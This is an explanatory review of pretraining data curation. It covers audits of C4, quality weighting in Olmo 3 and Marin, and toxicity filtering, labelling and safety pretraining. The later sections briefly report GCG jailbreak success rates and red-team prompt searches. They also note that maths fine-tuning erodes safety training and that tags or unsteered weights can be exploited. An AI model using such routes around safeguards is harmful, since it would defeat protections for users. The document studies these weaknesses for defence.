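The audits mostly show changes in a corpus, which need not produce equally large changes in a model. Dodge and colleagues compared the two in one case. A question-answering model built on T5 associated "Jewish" with positive answers 67% of the time and "Arab" 37%, and C4 also used more positive words around "Jewish". They acknowledged that this did not establish causation, and the comparison concerned text that C4 had kept.

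Better evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, for which Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after filtering it further with Perspective API. The filtering made the models less toxic, but it also increased their loss on other text, and the increase was larger for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the loss was practically the same for men and women without this filtering, but higher for women with it.

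The strictest filter in this experiment kept only 22% of C4's documents, far fewer than a typical harm filter would. A higher loss also doesn't necessarily produce worse answers: human raters saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the filtered models' writing was. Welbl and colleagues also warn that a bias can be serious even when the gap in loss is small. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested output quality more directly and found that detoxified models were worse at continuing text in African American English, but it detoxified the model rather than the corpus.

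*Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that popular filters for image-and-text models systematically exclude non-English material that can improve a model's overall performance. If the same is true for text models, developers would have a reason to keep more non-English text even if they cared only about benchmark scores.

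## Olmo 3 and Marin: discarding low-quality text or sampling it less often

The audits of C4 and later filters mostly examine whose text a filter removes. Developers also need to know whether removing that text makes a model more capable. Two projects that publish their data and methods have tested parts of this question: the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, and Marin, whose largest model finished pretraining in November 2026. Both sort text by topic and quality score, then choose how often to sample each group during training. Both also remove some text outright.

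### Olmo 3's upsampling curves

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl and used simple rules to remove 84.9% of them. Most of the removed documents failed rules about length, symbols or repeated passages. A blocklist for web addresses removed less than 1% of the collection. Deduplication then cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or about 8 trillion tokens. They weighted web text only within the remaining 4% of the original documents.

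The team sorted what was left into 24 topics, including politics, religion and adult content, and split each topic into 20 quality bands of 5% each. The quality score comes from a small classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web text from chatbot conversations, instruction-following examples and answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. A high score roughly means that a page reads like a helpful explanation. Because pages are ranked only against others on the same topic, the classifier can't shift the corpus from food to politics, as GPT-3's classifier could by scoring political articles higher. It can still score some writers higher than others within a topic.

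To set each topic's share, the team trained many tiny 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each. Every model got a different random mix, and the team trained about five models for each topic or source being weighed. For each benchmark task, they fitted a regression that predicts the task's score from the shares in the mix. They then searched for the mix with the highest predicted average score, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The resulting mix greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software pages.

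In models with 1 billion parameters, the new web mix lowered the average bits per byte over 54 tasks by 0.056 compared with the natural proportions. Bits per byte is a form of the loss on benchmark text, where lower is better. Results got worse on thirteen tasks, by no more than 0.035 on any of them.

The topic shares don't settle how to treat good and bad pages within a topic. For that, each topic has an upsampling curve, which gives the number of times training uses a document at quality percentile $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

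$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<0.4\\[2pt] C\,(x-0.4)^{p}\,e^{\lambda(x-0.4)} & x\ge 0.4\end{cases}$$

The lowest-quality 40% of every topic gets a weight of zero. Above that, the weight rises with quality, and $p$ and $\lambda$ control how steeply. The area under the weight curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and no quality band may average more than seven repeats.

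Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the developer wants 150 billion from it. If $p=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the curve is a straight line above the 40th percentile, and $C$ is about 8.3. A flat filter that keeps the top 40% would reach the same total by repeating everything it keeps 3.75 times.

| Quality percentile | Tokens available | Tokens used, flat filter | Tokens used, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
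| 0–40 | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60 | 20 billion | 0 | 17 billion |
| 60–80 | 20 billion | 75 billion | 50 billion |
| 80–100 | 20 billion | 75 billion | 83 billion |

The filter gives a page just above its threshold the same weight as the best page in the topic, and discards one just below it. With the curve, the model trains on the top 5% of pages 4.8 times on average, but on only about a fifth of the weakest band kept.

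Ettinger and colleagues compared their curve with flat filters by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. A run that short would not normally need to repeat any text, even from the top 5% of the pool. They therefore made each filtered dataset small enough that its text repeated as often as it would in a run of 4.51 trillion tokens.

| Selection | Question answering | Maths | Code |
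|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, 1.1 repeats | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, 1.8 repeats | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, 5.6 repeats | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5%, 11.1 repeats | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's curve | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve beat the best filter on all three groups of tasks, with a loss 3% lower on question answering, 12% lower on maths and 18% lower on code. The ranking of the four filters varied by task. Keeping only the top 5% gave the best result of the four on maths but the worst on question answering.

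This is good evidence for weighting text by quality instead of using one threshold. It is weaker evidence against removing text, since the curve also drops the bottom 40% and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the whole pool. In another test, combining the topic shares with the quality curves worked better than using either alone.

### Marin's thousand small runs

Marin starts from datasets built by others. Held counts 152 of them, with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, mostly from a few organisations such as NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute. Marin's pipeline, Datakit, removes duplicates, which make up 2.13 trillion tokens. It also removes every document it flags for sharing an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark. These documents contain another 13.66 billion tokens. Together these steps remove about 8.5% of the tokens. The project uses only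 datasets whose licences or creators permit model training, and if a creator withdraws material, Marin loses it at the next download.

Marin's 8.5% is much smaller than Olmo 3's 84.9%, but Marin's corpus isn't necessarily closer to the raw web, because many of its source datasets had already been through filters like Olmo 3's. If the Allen Institute dropped a page for being too short, Marin can't give that page a small weight unless another dataset contains it.

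Datakit sorts the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. It uses separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different weights on the buckets, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from those weights. Held argues for keeping weaker text because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy too.

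There are about five experiments per bucket, the same ratio that Ettinger and colleagues used. That may be enough to estimate each bucket's own effect, but 200 buckets form 19,900 pairs, so a thousand runs can't show how every pair interacts. The method also assumes that a mix that suits small models suits large ones. But Gu and colleagues found that a source must make up more of the mix for small models to learn from it than for large ones, so the regression could show no benefit from a rare source even though a large model would learn from it.

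The model trained with this system has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The team planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific text, code and records of agents at work (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). That would average less than one pass through Datakit's 23 trillion remaining tokens, though some buckets may repeat while others are barely used. The team also changed the data mix during the run (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

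Dial's account also illustrates why these projects tune their weights to benchmarks instead of the training loss. An earlier Marin model was trained on more code than another, and code is easier to predict, so their training losses were not directly comparable. A developer who chose weights to minimise the training loss would favour the most predictable text.

### Why perfect training would not need a filter

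Suppose a model's test text comes from the same distribution $p$ as the raw corpus, and the trained model assigns each document $x$ a probability $q(x)$. Its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and is zero only when they are equal. With unlimited capacity, data and computing power, a model trained on the raw corpus would reach $q=p$. A model trained on a filtered corpus would learn a different distribution, so it could only do worse on this test.

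In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) define real data quality by how models trained on clean text perform on dirty text. Clean text would have real quality if training on it beat training on dirty text even when the model is tested on dirty text. The advantage would then have to come from clean text being easier to optimise on.

Most developers care more about good answers than about predicting typical web pages. But a perfect learner would lose little on good text by reading bad text as well. Let good documents make up a share $a$ of the corpus, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that a perfect model trained only on good documents would give to $x$. The model trained on everything gives $x$ a probability of at least $a\,g(x)$, so

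$$-\log_2 q(x) \le -\log_2 g(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{a}$$

If only 10% of the corpus is good, the extra loss is at most 3.3 bits for the whole document, or about 0.003 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. In effect, the model has to infer the kind of document from its text, and the first few lines are usually enough. The extra loss can matter more for a short prompt such as "a tomato is a", because it is spread over fewer tokens.

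Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two ways in which choosing data can help. "Advancement" improves the best result a model can reach even with unlimited data, while "acceleration" lets the model reach the same result with less data. They show that advancement requires a mismatch between the training text and the target text that reweighting the data can correct. Without a mismatch, the uncurated corpus already gives the best final result, and selection can only accelerate training.

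They illustrate this with a simple classifier trained on two sources, one noisier than the other, that count equally in the test. Giving the noisier source more weight helps when data is scarce, but as the data grows, this advantage disappears and equal weights become best. If the test counts one source more than the other, the best weights, with enough data, match the test's proportions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In one experiment, they trained on seven sources, including books, code and Wikipedia, and gave each source equal importance in the test. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. Sampling the sources equally gave 19.71, while five methods for optimising the weights gave between 19.66 and 20.17, with uncertainties of 0.12 to 0.17. Two of the five, Skill-It and Aioli, reweight online, adjusting the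 weights during training. They scored 19.68 and 19.77, so they did no better than equal weights either.

Results on some individual sources changed more than those averages did. With a method called DoGE, perplexity on books fell from 39.6 to 35.5, but on code it rose from 5.2 to 6.7. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking for a mismatch between the training text and the target text before spending money on data selection. To do this, a developer trains one model on the uncurated mix and compares its loss on the two, after correcting for any general difference in how hard they are to predict. If the losses clearly differ, better data weights might bring a lasting gain. A difference near zero makes a lasting gain less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two quite different sets of text can produce the same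 loss.

For Olmo 3 and Marin, the target is benchmark performance, and the average web page is very different from a maths problem. Because this mismatch is large, some of the benefit of their sampling weights could last even with much more training.

### What a quality score selects for

The same mismatch may explain much of the success of quality classifiers. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text selected by classifiers with different reference sets of "good" text. For most reference sets, stricter selection improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the strictest selections often made the models worse at predicting the reference set. For two of the sets, these models predicted the reference text less accurately than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

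The reason lies in how the classifier ranks documents. If it is well trained, its ranking follows the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

which resembles the ratio that OpenAI turned into image weights for DALL·E 2. A document can score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. Strict selection therefore favours the part of the reference set that looks least like ordinary web text, and neglects the rest. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this part was also closest to the benchmark. In some tests, training on the selected web text even beat training on the reference set, although the reference set was large enough to train on.

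They then checked whether the classifiers' scores met their own definition of quality. In mixtures they built from clean and dirty documents, training on cleaner text helped with dirty text, as the definition requires. Text selected by the quality classifiers did not show this pattern. They conclude that the scores mostly capture similarity in style or subject.

### When compute or good text runs short

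Real training budgets are far from unlimited. A developer training on 5 trillion tokens has to leave out most of the web, and every token of spam takes the place of something more useful. So a filter can help at today's budgets even if, as Mohri and colleagues expect, unfiltered web text would work better with a large enough budget.

Another problem with a strict filter is that it leaves less text to train on. Data pipelines typically discard most of the text they collect, sometimes up to 99%, according to *Recycling the Web* (2025). Keeping 1% of the 240 trillion tokens in Li and colleagues' pool would leave 2.4 trillion, so an 18-trillion-token run like Marin's would have to go through them seven and a half times.

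Repeated text gradually loses its value. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied runs that combined a small target dataset with plentiful general text. If the target dataset has $D$ tokens and fills a fraction $h$ of a run of $T$ tokens, the run repeats it $r = hT/D$ times. They estimate the amount of fresh data that these repeats are worth, following earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, as

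$$D_{\text{effective}} = D\left(1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the experiments. The first few passes count almost in full, and no number of passes can be worth more than $1+r_1$ fresh ones. If $r_1$ were 10, for example, 4 passes would be worth 3.6 fresh ones, 16 would be worth 8.8 and 40 would be worth 10.8. Eventually more repeats do harm, as the model starts to memorise the target text and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

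Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes through a single dataset were nearly as good as fresh data, and many developers came to treat four as a practical ceiling. Sedova and colleagues, in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, found that a small dataset mixed with plentiful fresh text could be worth repeating 15 to 20 times. The fresh text seems to slow memorisation. This favours keeping a broad corpus and weighting it, because the ordinary text lets a developer repeat the best text more often.

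The best number of repeats grew with the length of the run but fell as models got larger. In one setting with 50 million German tokens mixed into English, the best share for German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model five times its size. The larger models still reached a lower loss on German. Olmo 3's limit of seven repeats is lower than 15 to 20, which may well be right given that its models have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

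Sedova and colleagues also tested whether a developer who runs short of good text should repeat the best of it or loosen the filter. They scored web documents with the DataComp-LM quality classifier and mixed the higher-scoring ones into the general pool. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, and models overfitted when it made up more than 10% of the mix. The top 10% could make up as much as 40% of the mix without causing overfitting.

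The best threshold also changed during training. Keeping the top 5% worked best early on, but after about 5 billion tokens the top 10% worked better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Sedova and colleagues measured this loss on the data used to train the quality classifier, which should favour strict selection, so the looser filter's lower loss is more convincing. The result supports loosening a filter that forces heavy repetition, though a developer with plenty of good text would have less reason to do so.

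Better training methods could reduce the harm from repeating data. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on text in which the best weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation) was about 30 times the usual value when data was limited and compute was not. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models helped further. In the paper's own experiments on molecules, a model that went over the same data many times matched models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data. If such methods work in large language models, strict filters will become more practical, because models will be able to learn more from a small collection.

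### How much better data has been worth

Data selection has a strong record in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an open model recipe and a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, improvements in data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models.

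The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could combine a new corpus with an old model design and still get most of the benefit. But the figure of 12.0 includes the effects of changes other than filtering. The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later corpora drew on scrapes of the whole web and used better text extraction and better classifiers. Patel and Han did not estimate how much each change contributed.

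Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about fifty million times fewer than Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Patel and Han suspect that data selection matters less for large models. A small model has limited capacity, but a large one may have enough to learn from mediocre text without losing much else. Companies also train large models on far more text than would be optimal if they only had to pay for training, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. This makes the repetition caused by a strict filter more harmful.

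Results from a new method suggest that pipelines have also been discarding usable text because they extract it poorly from web pages. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces the usual text extraction, rules and quality classifier with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data. The model takes a page's raw HTML and either turns it into training text or discards it. From the same web pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DataComp-LM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, a newer corpus.

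Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters reached up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte on this text than on either alternative. Using a language model on the whole web would take a lot of compute, so Liang trained a series of much smaller models to imitate it. The smaller models matched 94.6% of the original's decisions about what to discard, and models trained on the text they selected did even better.

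This weakens the assumption that a developer has to choose between more text and better text. It doesn't settle whether to remove or reweight the lower-quality text, because the method still discards the pages its written description rules out. If the developer publishes it, a plain-English description is at least easier for outsiders to criticise than a classifier's parameters.

### Weights follow the benchmarks

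Ettinger and colleagues showed how closely a data mix follows its target. They used the same method to optimise separate mixes for question answering, maths and code, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The scores are again in bits per byte.

| What the mix was tuned for | Question answering | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (natural proportions) | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
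| Question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Maths | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| All three (Olmo 3's mix) | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mix did best on its own target, and every tuned mix beat the natural proportions on all three. The method sets the number of political or religious pages in the training data partly by their effect on scores in question answering, maths and code. Two mixes could have the same predicted score but differ in how often they include a dialect, or in how they portray women or AI systems, and the search would not favour either one.

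Selecting data can also inflate benchmark scores. In their work on the Gaperon language models, Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination. This is plausible because pages that reproduce exam questions with their answers resemble the explanations such filters are often trained to score highly. Marin's check for exact 13-word matches should catch copied questions but could miss paraphrased ones.

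A developer could include bias in the same regression by adding a test for it to the list of tasks. The test would have to work on tiny models, which can't hold a useful conversation. One candidate is the gap in loss between tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, which Welbl and colleagues measured in their filtered models. Adding it would probably worsen results on the other benchmarks, but the developer could use the small runs to estimate by how much before starting the main run.

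## Toxic text: removing it, keeping it or labelling it

Toxicity filters are meant to change how a model behaves, whereas quality filters are meant to make it more capable. Toxic text is insulting, threatening or obscene, and developers usually find it with a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments. A model trained on less abuse should produce less of it, but may also be worse at recognising it, and later training can suppress abusive output anyway. A third option is to keep the text and label it.

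### Less abuse, but less ability to recognise it

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4, without its banned-word filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, code and research papers. For some models, they used Perspective API to score every document for toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

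Models trained on data with the strictest toxicity filtering generated the least toxic text. But after fine-tuning on examples of hateful and harmless posts, they were the worst at telling the two apart. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, were the best at this on every dataset. Toxicity filtering also lowered the average score on question-answering tasks unrelated to abuse.

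| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | –0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | –1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | –2.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | –2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the stricter filters also left less text to train on, which could explain the lower scores. This is probably not the whole explanation, because one of their quality filters removed 54% of C4 and still raised the average score by 0.7%. The kind of text removed may matter more than the amount. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but were also among the best-written text. A model trained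 without books wrote less toxic text and was slightly worse at recognising toxicity.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2

Meta only lightly filtered the pretraining data for its 2023 open-weight model. It left out some websites with a lot of personal information, but according to *Llama 2* (2023) it did no additional filtering. Meta wanted the model to be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech and to need fewer examples for safety tuning. It also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data, a danger known from audits of C4. To support the claim about safety tuning, *Llama 2* cites earlier studies and Meta's own observation of models with lighter filtering. That observation is weak evidence if those models also differed in other ways.

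Meta kept little abusive text. Its toxicity classifier gave about 0.2% of English documents a score of 0.5 or more. But each document's score was an average over its lines, so a long page with a few vile comments would have passed as clean. The largest Llama 2 base model gave toxic continuations to 24.6% of the prompts in ToxiGen, a test about minority groups, compared with 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation. Meta suspected that light filtering partly explained why its models did no better than others, and warned developers not to deploy them without safety tuning.

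Other developers still filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists automated removal of "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus, followed by post-training for safety.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Few people now use a base model directly, so its toxicity matters less than the toxicity that remains after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text could make it easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

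All the models trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, so those with more 4chan data trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues therefore also compared models at equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%, where guessing would give 25%, so the 4chan posts had little effect on general knowledge.

### How entangled a concept is

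The reason to expect a benefit has to do with how a network represents concepts. Toxicity, like the cruelty that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activations. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

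$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a unit vector along the concept's direction, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The absolute value is there because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones.

For example, three lines through a point on a sheet of paper can represent three concepts. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60° apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two lines are 20° apart and the third is 80° from both, the first two concepts each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17.

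Entanglement matters to anyone who wants to edit the model. Subtracting $\alpha v_{\text{toxic}}$ from the activations also changes their component along another concept $j$ by

$$-\alpha\,(v_j\cdot v_{\text{toxic}})$$

If the cosine is 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from the other concept, which might be harmless and useful.

Li and colleagues suspected that concepts rare in the training data end up more entangled. They tested this in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional internal state, using data from three Markov chains (random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before). The chains produced twelve features, and for any twelve directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 0.43. When one chain supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As it supplied more,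 their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

This suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how much toxic text a real model needs. For the Olmo models, the researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached high accuracy, which helps because steering changes only the most accurate ones.

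The probes are indirect evidence, since a concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists include names for groups of people, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second. Steering a model away from toxicity may therefore make it less likely to mention those groups, much as C4's word list removed harmless pages about them.

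### Toxicity after steering

Activation steering pushes a model away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Li and colleagues applied it to the 30 best attention heads at three strengths, then used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the model's continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two tests.

Without steering, the models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell to a minimum at a 10% share, for all three steering strengths, and then rose again, though it stayed below the level for the model trained only on C4. The table compares the 10% model with the C4 model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

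| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

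The fairest comparison is between rows with a similar loss, because stronger steering does more damage to the model's writing. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests than the C4 model with medium steering, and its loss was lower too. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The last row has the best scores but also a much higher loss of 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, up from 14 without steering.

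Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of post-training. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5. The best score was 26.9, with 15% 4chan data. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the gap was small, with the C4 model at 39.3 and the best 4chan model at 37.5.

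They also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the C4 model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, the gap between the two steered models could be due to chance.

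The experiment supports adding abusive text to a clean corpus more strongly than it supports leaving a raw corpus unfiltered. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, and the smallest share of 4chan text added was 5%, far more than the 0.2% of documents that Meta's classifier found toxic. Li and colleagues say that 25% was deliberately excessive and that developers should find the right share by experiment. That share could well be lower for large models, which can learn from rarer sources. The abusive text already in any web corpus may be enough for them to learn a clear concept of toxicity.

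The benefit also depends on steering being applied whenever the model runs. Without it, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model on both tests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can ensure this, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering.

### Labelling text as good or bad

Labelling toxic text lets a model learn from it and gives developers a way to request non-toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering and reweighting. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and gave each sentence $x$ a score $R(x)$. For toxicity, the score was minus the probability, according to the Detoxify classifier, that the sentence was toxic. They did the same for two other faults, leaking personal information and breaking the style rules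 for Python code.

Three of their methods correspond to the main choices a developer has:

- Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and went over the rest several times.
- Reward-weighted training kept every sentence but multiplied its contribution to training by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a sentence that is certainly toxic counts about 0.14 times as much as a harmless one.
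- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learned to predict the text as usual, and in use the developer started it off with the "good" tag.

In theory, conditional training produces the same sort of writing as a filter. If a perfect model learns how often each sentence follows each tag, then

$$P(x\mid\text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

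where $p(x)$ is the sentence's frequency in the corpus and $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. That is exactly the distribution that remains after removing every bad sentence. The difference is that the network has also trained on the bad ones, and can use whatever facts and grammar it picked up from them.

Conditional training, which uses tags, worked best overall. It lowered the average toxicity of the models' writing from 0.0141 under standard pretraining to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, and matched standard pretraining on most tests of ability. Filtering also worked well and gave the best score for Python style, but it reduced ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Reward-weighted training reduced the unwanted text only slightly and still made the models less capable.

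That last result is evidence against reweighting as a way to remove a behaviour, at least in such small models. A low weight makes toxic sentences rarer in effect but, unlike a tag, doesn't identify what they have in common. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more targeted kind of weighting. It estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the worst tokens during training. A much smaller model can make these estimates, which reduces the computation needed.

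Models did worse on all three tasks when Korbak and colleagues introduced the tags only for the second half or last tenth of training than when they used them from the start. They also had another model search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behaviour. The conditionally trained models resisted these attacks much better than standard ones, but every method's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds without levelling off.

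The same classifier scored the training text and judged the finished models, which weakens these results because a model could score well by learning to write toxic text that the classifier misses. The tags can also be misused, since a model prompted with the "bad" tag tends to write toxic text. A developer who releases the weights would want to remove that tag first, but a determined user might still find a way to recreate it.

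Labels have not always worked this well. Li and colleagues tried two older labelling methods, which add a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the training text. Both roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, to 22.0 and 19.0, but barely reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Rewriting what a filter would remove

Toxicity classifiers miss many kinds of harmful text, because a polite page can still promote something dangerous. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an advert for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters it audited did not flag. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a broader measure, a safety score from 0 for harmless text to 5 for the worst, covering subjects from terrorism to financial advice. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and treated risky text in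 four ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 so that it kept the facts but explained the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynchings to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
- The refusals also became articles on moral questions, written like ordinary educational web pages.
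- A special tag, inserted at random into about 5% of the positions in unsafe text, marked it as potentially unsafe.

Unlike the tag in conditional training, this one is used to filter candidate answers while the model writes. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidates and checks how likely the unsafe tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then continues with the most probable of the rest.

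All the models went through the same safety tuning, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which seems harmless but is known to weaken safety training. This nearly quadrupled the compliance rate of the model with standard pretraining. The table shows the rates after the maths training, and each row from the third down adds to the row above it.

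| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding tags and using SafeBeam | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The gap is only five percentage points, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found a similar result. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained on safe text, with the rewritten text and refusals added from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The base model that never received either was the least safe of the four.

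The results for the rewritten text complicate the claim that a model must read bad text to avoid it. Compliance fell by ten points when the model read about the same subjects in a responsible form, without the original pages. The model may need to know that lynchings happened and why they were wrong, but it may not need to read the postcard page. The results for the refusals are less informative on this point, because refusals closely resemble the behaviour the test measures. A model trained on refusals throughout pretraining should be better at refusing, regardless of what it knows about harm.

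The tags seemed to work much better in pretraining, where 8% of harmful requests succeeded, than in fine-tuning alone, where about 30% did. But the 8% result is for the full recipe, including all the synthetic text, so the tags probably account for only part of the improvement. Like the steering of the 4chan model, SafeBeam protects only the people who use it.

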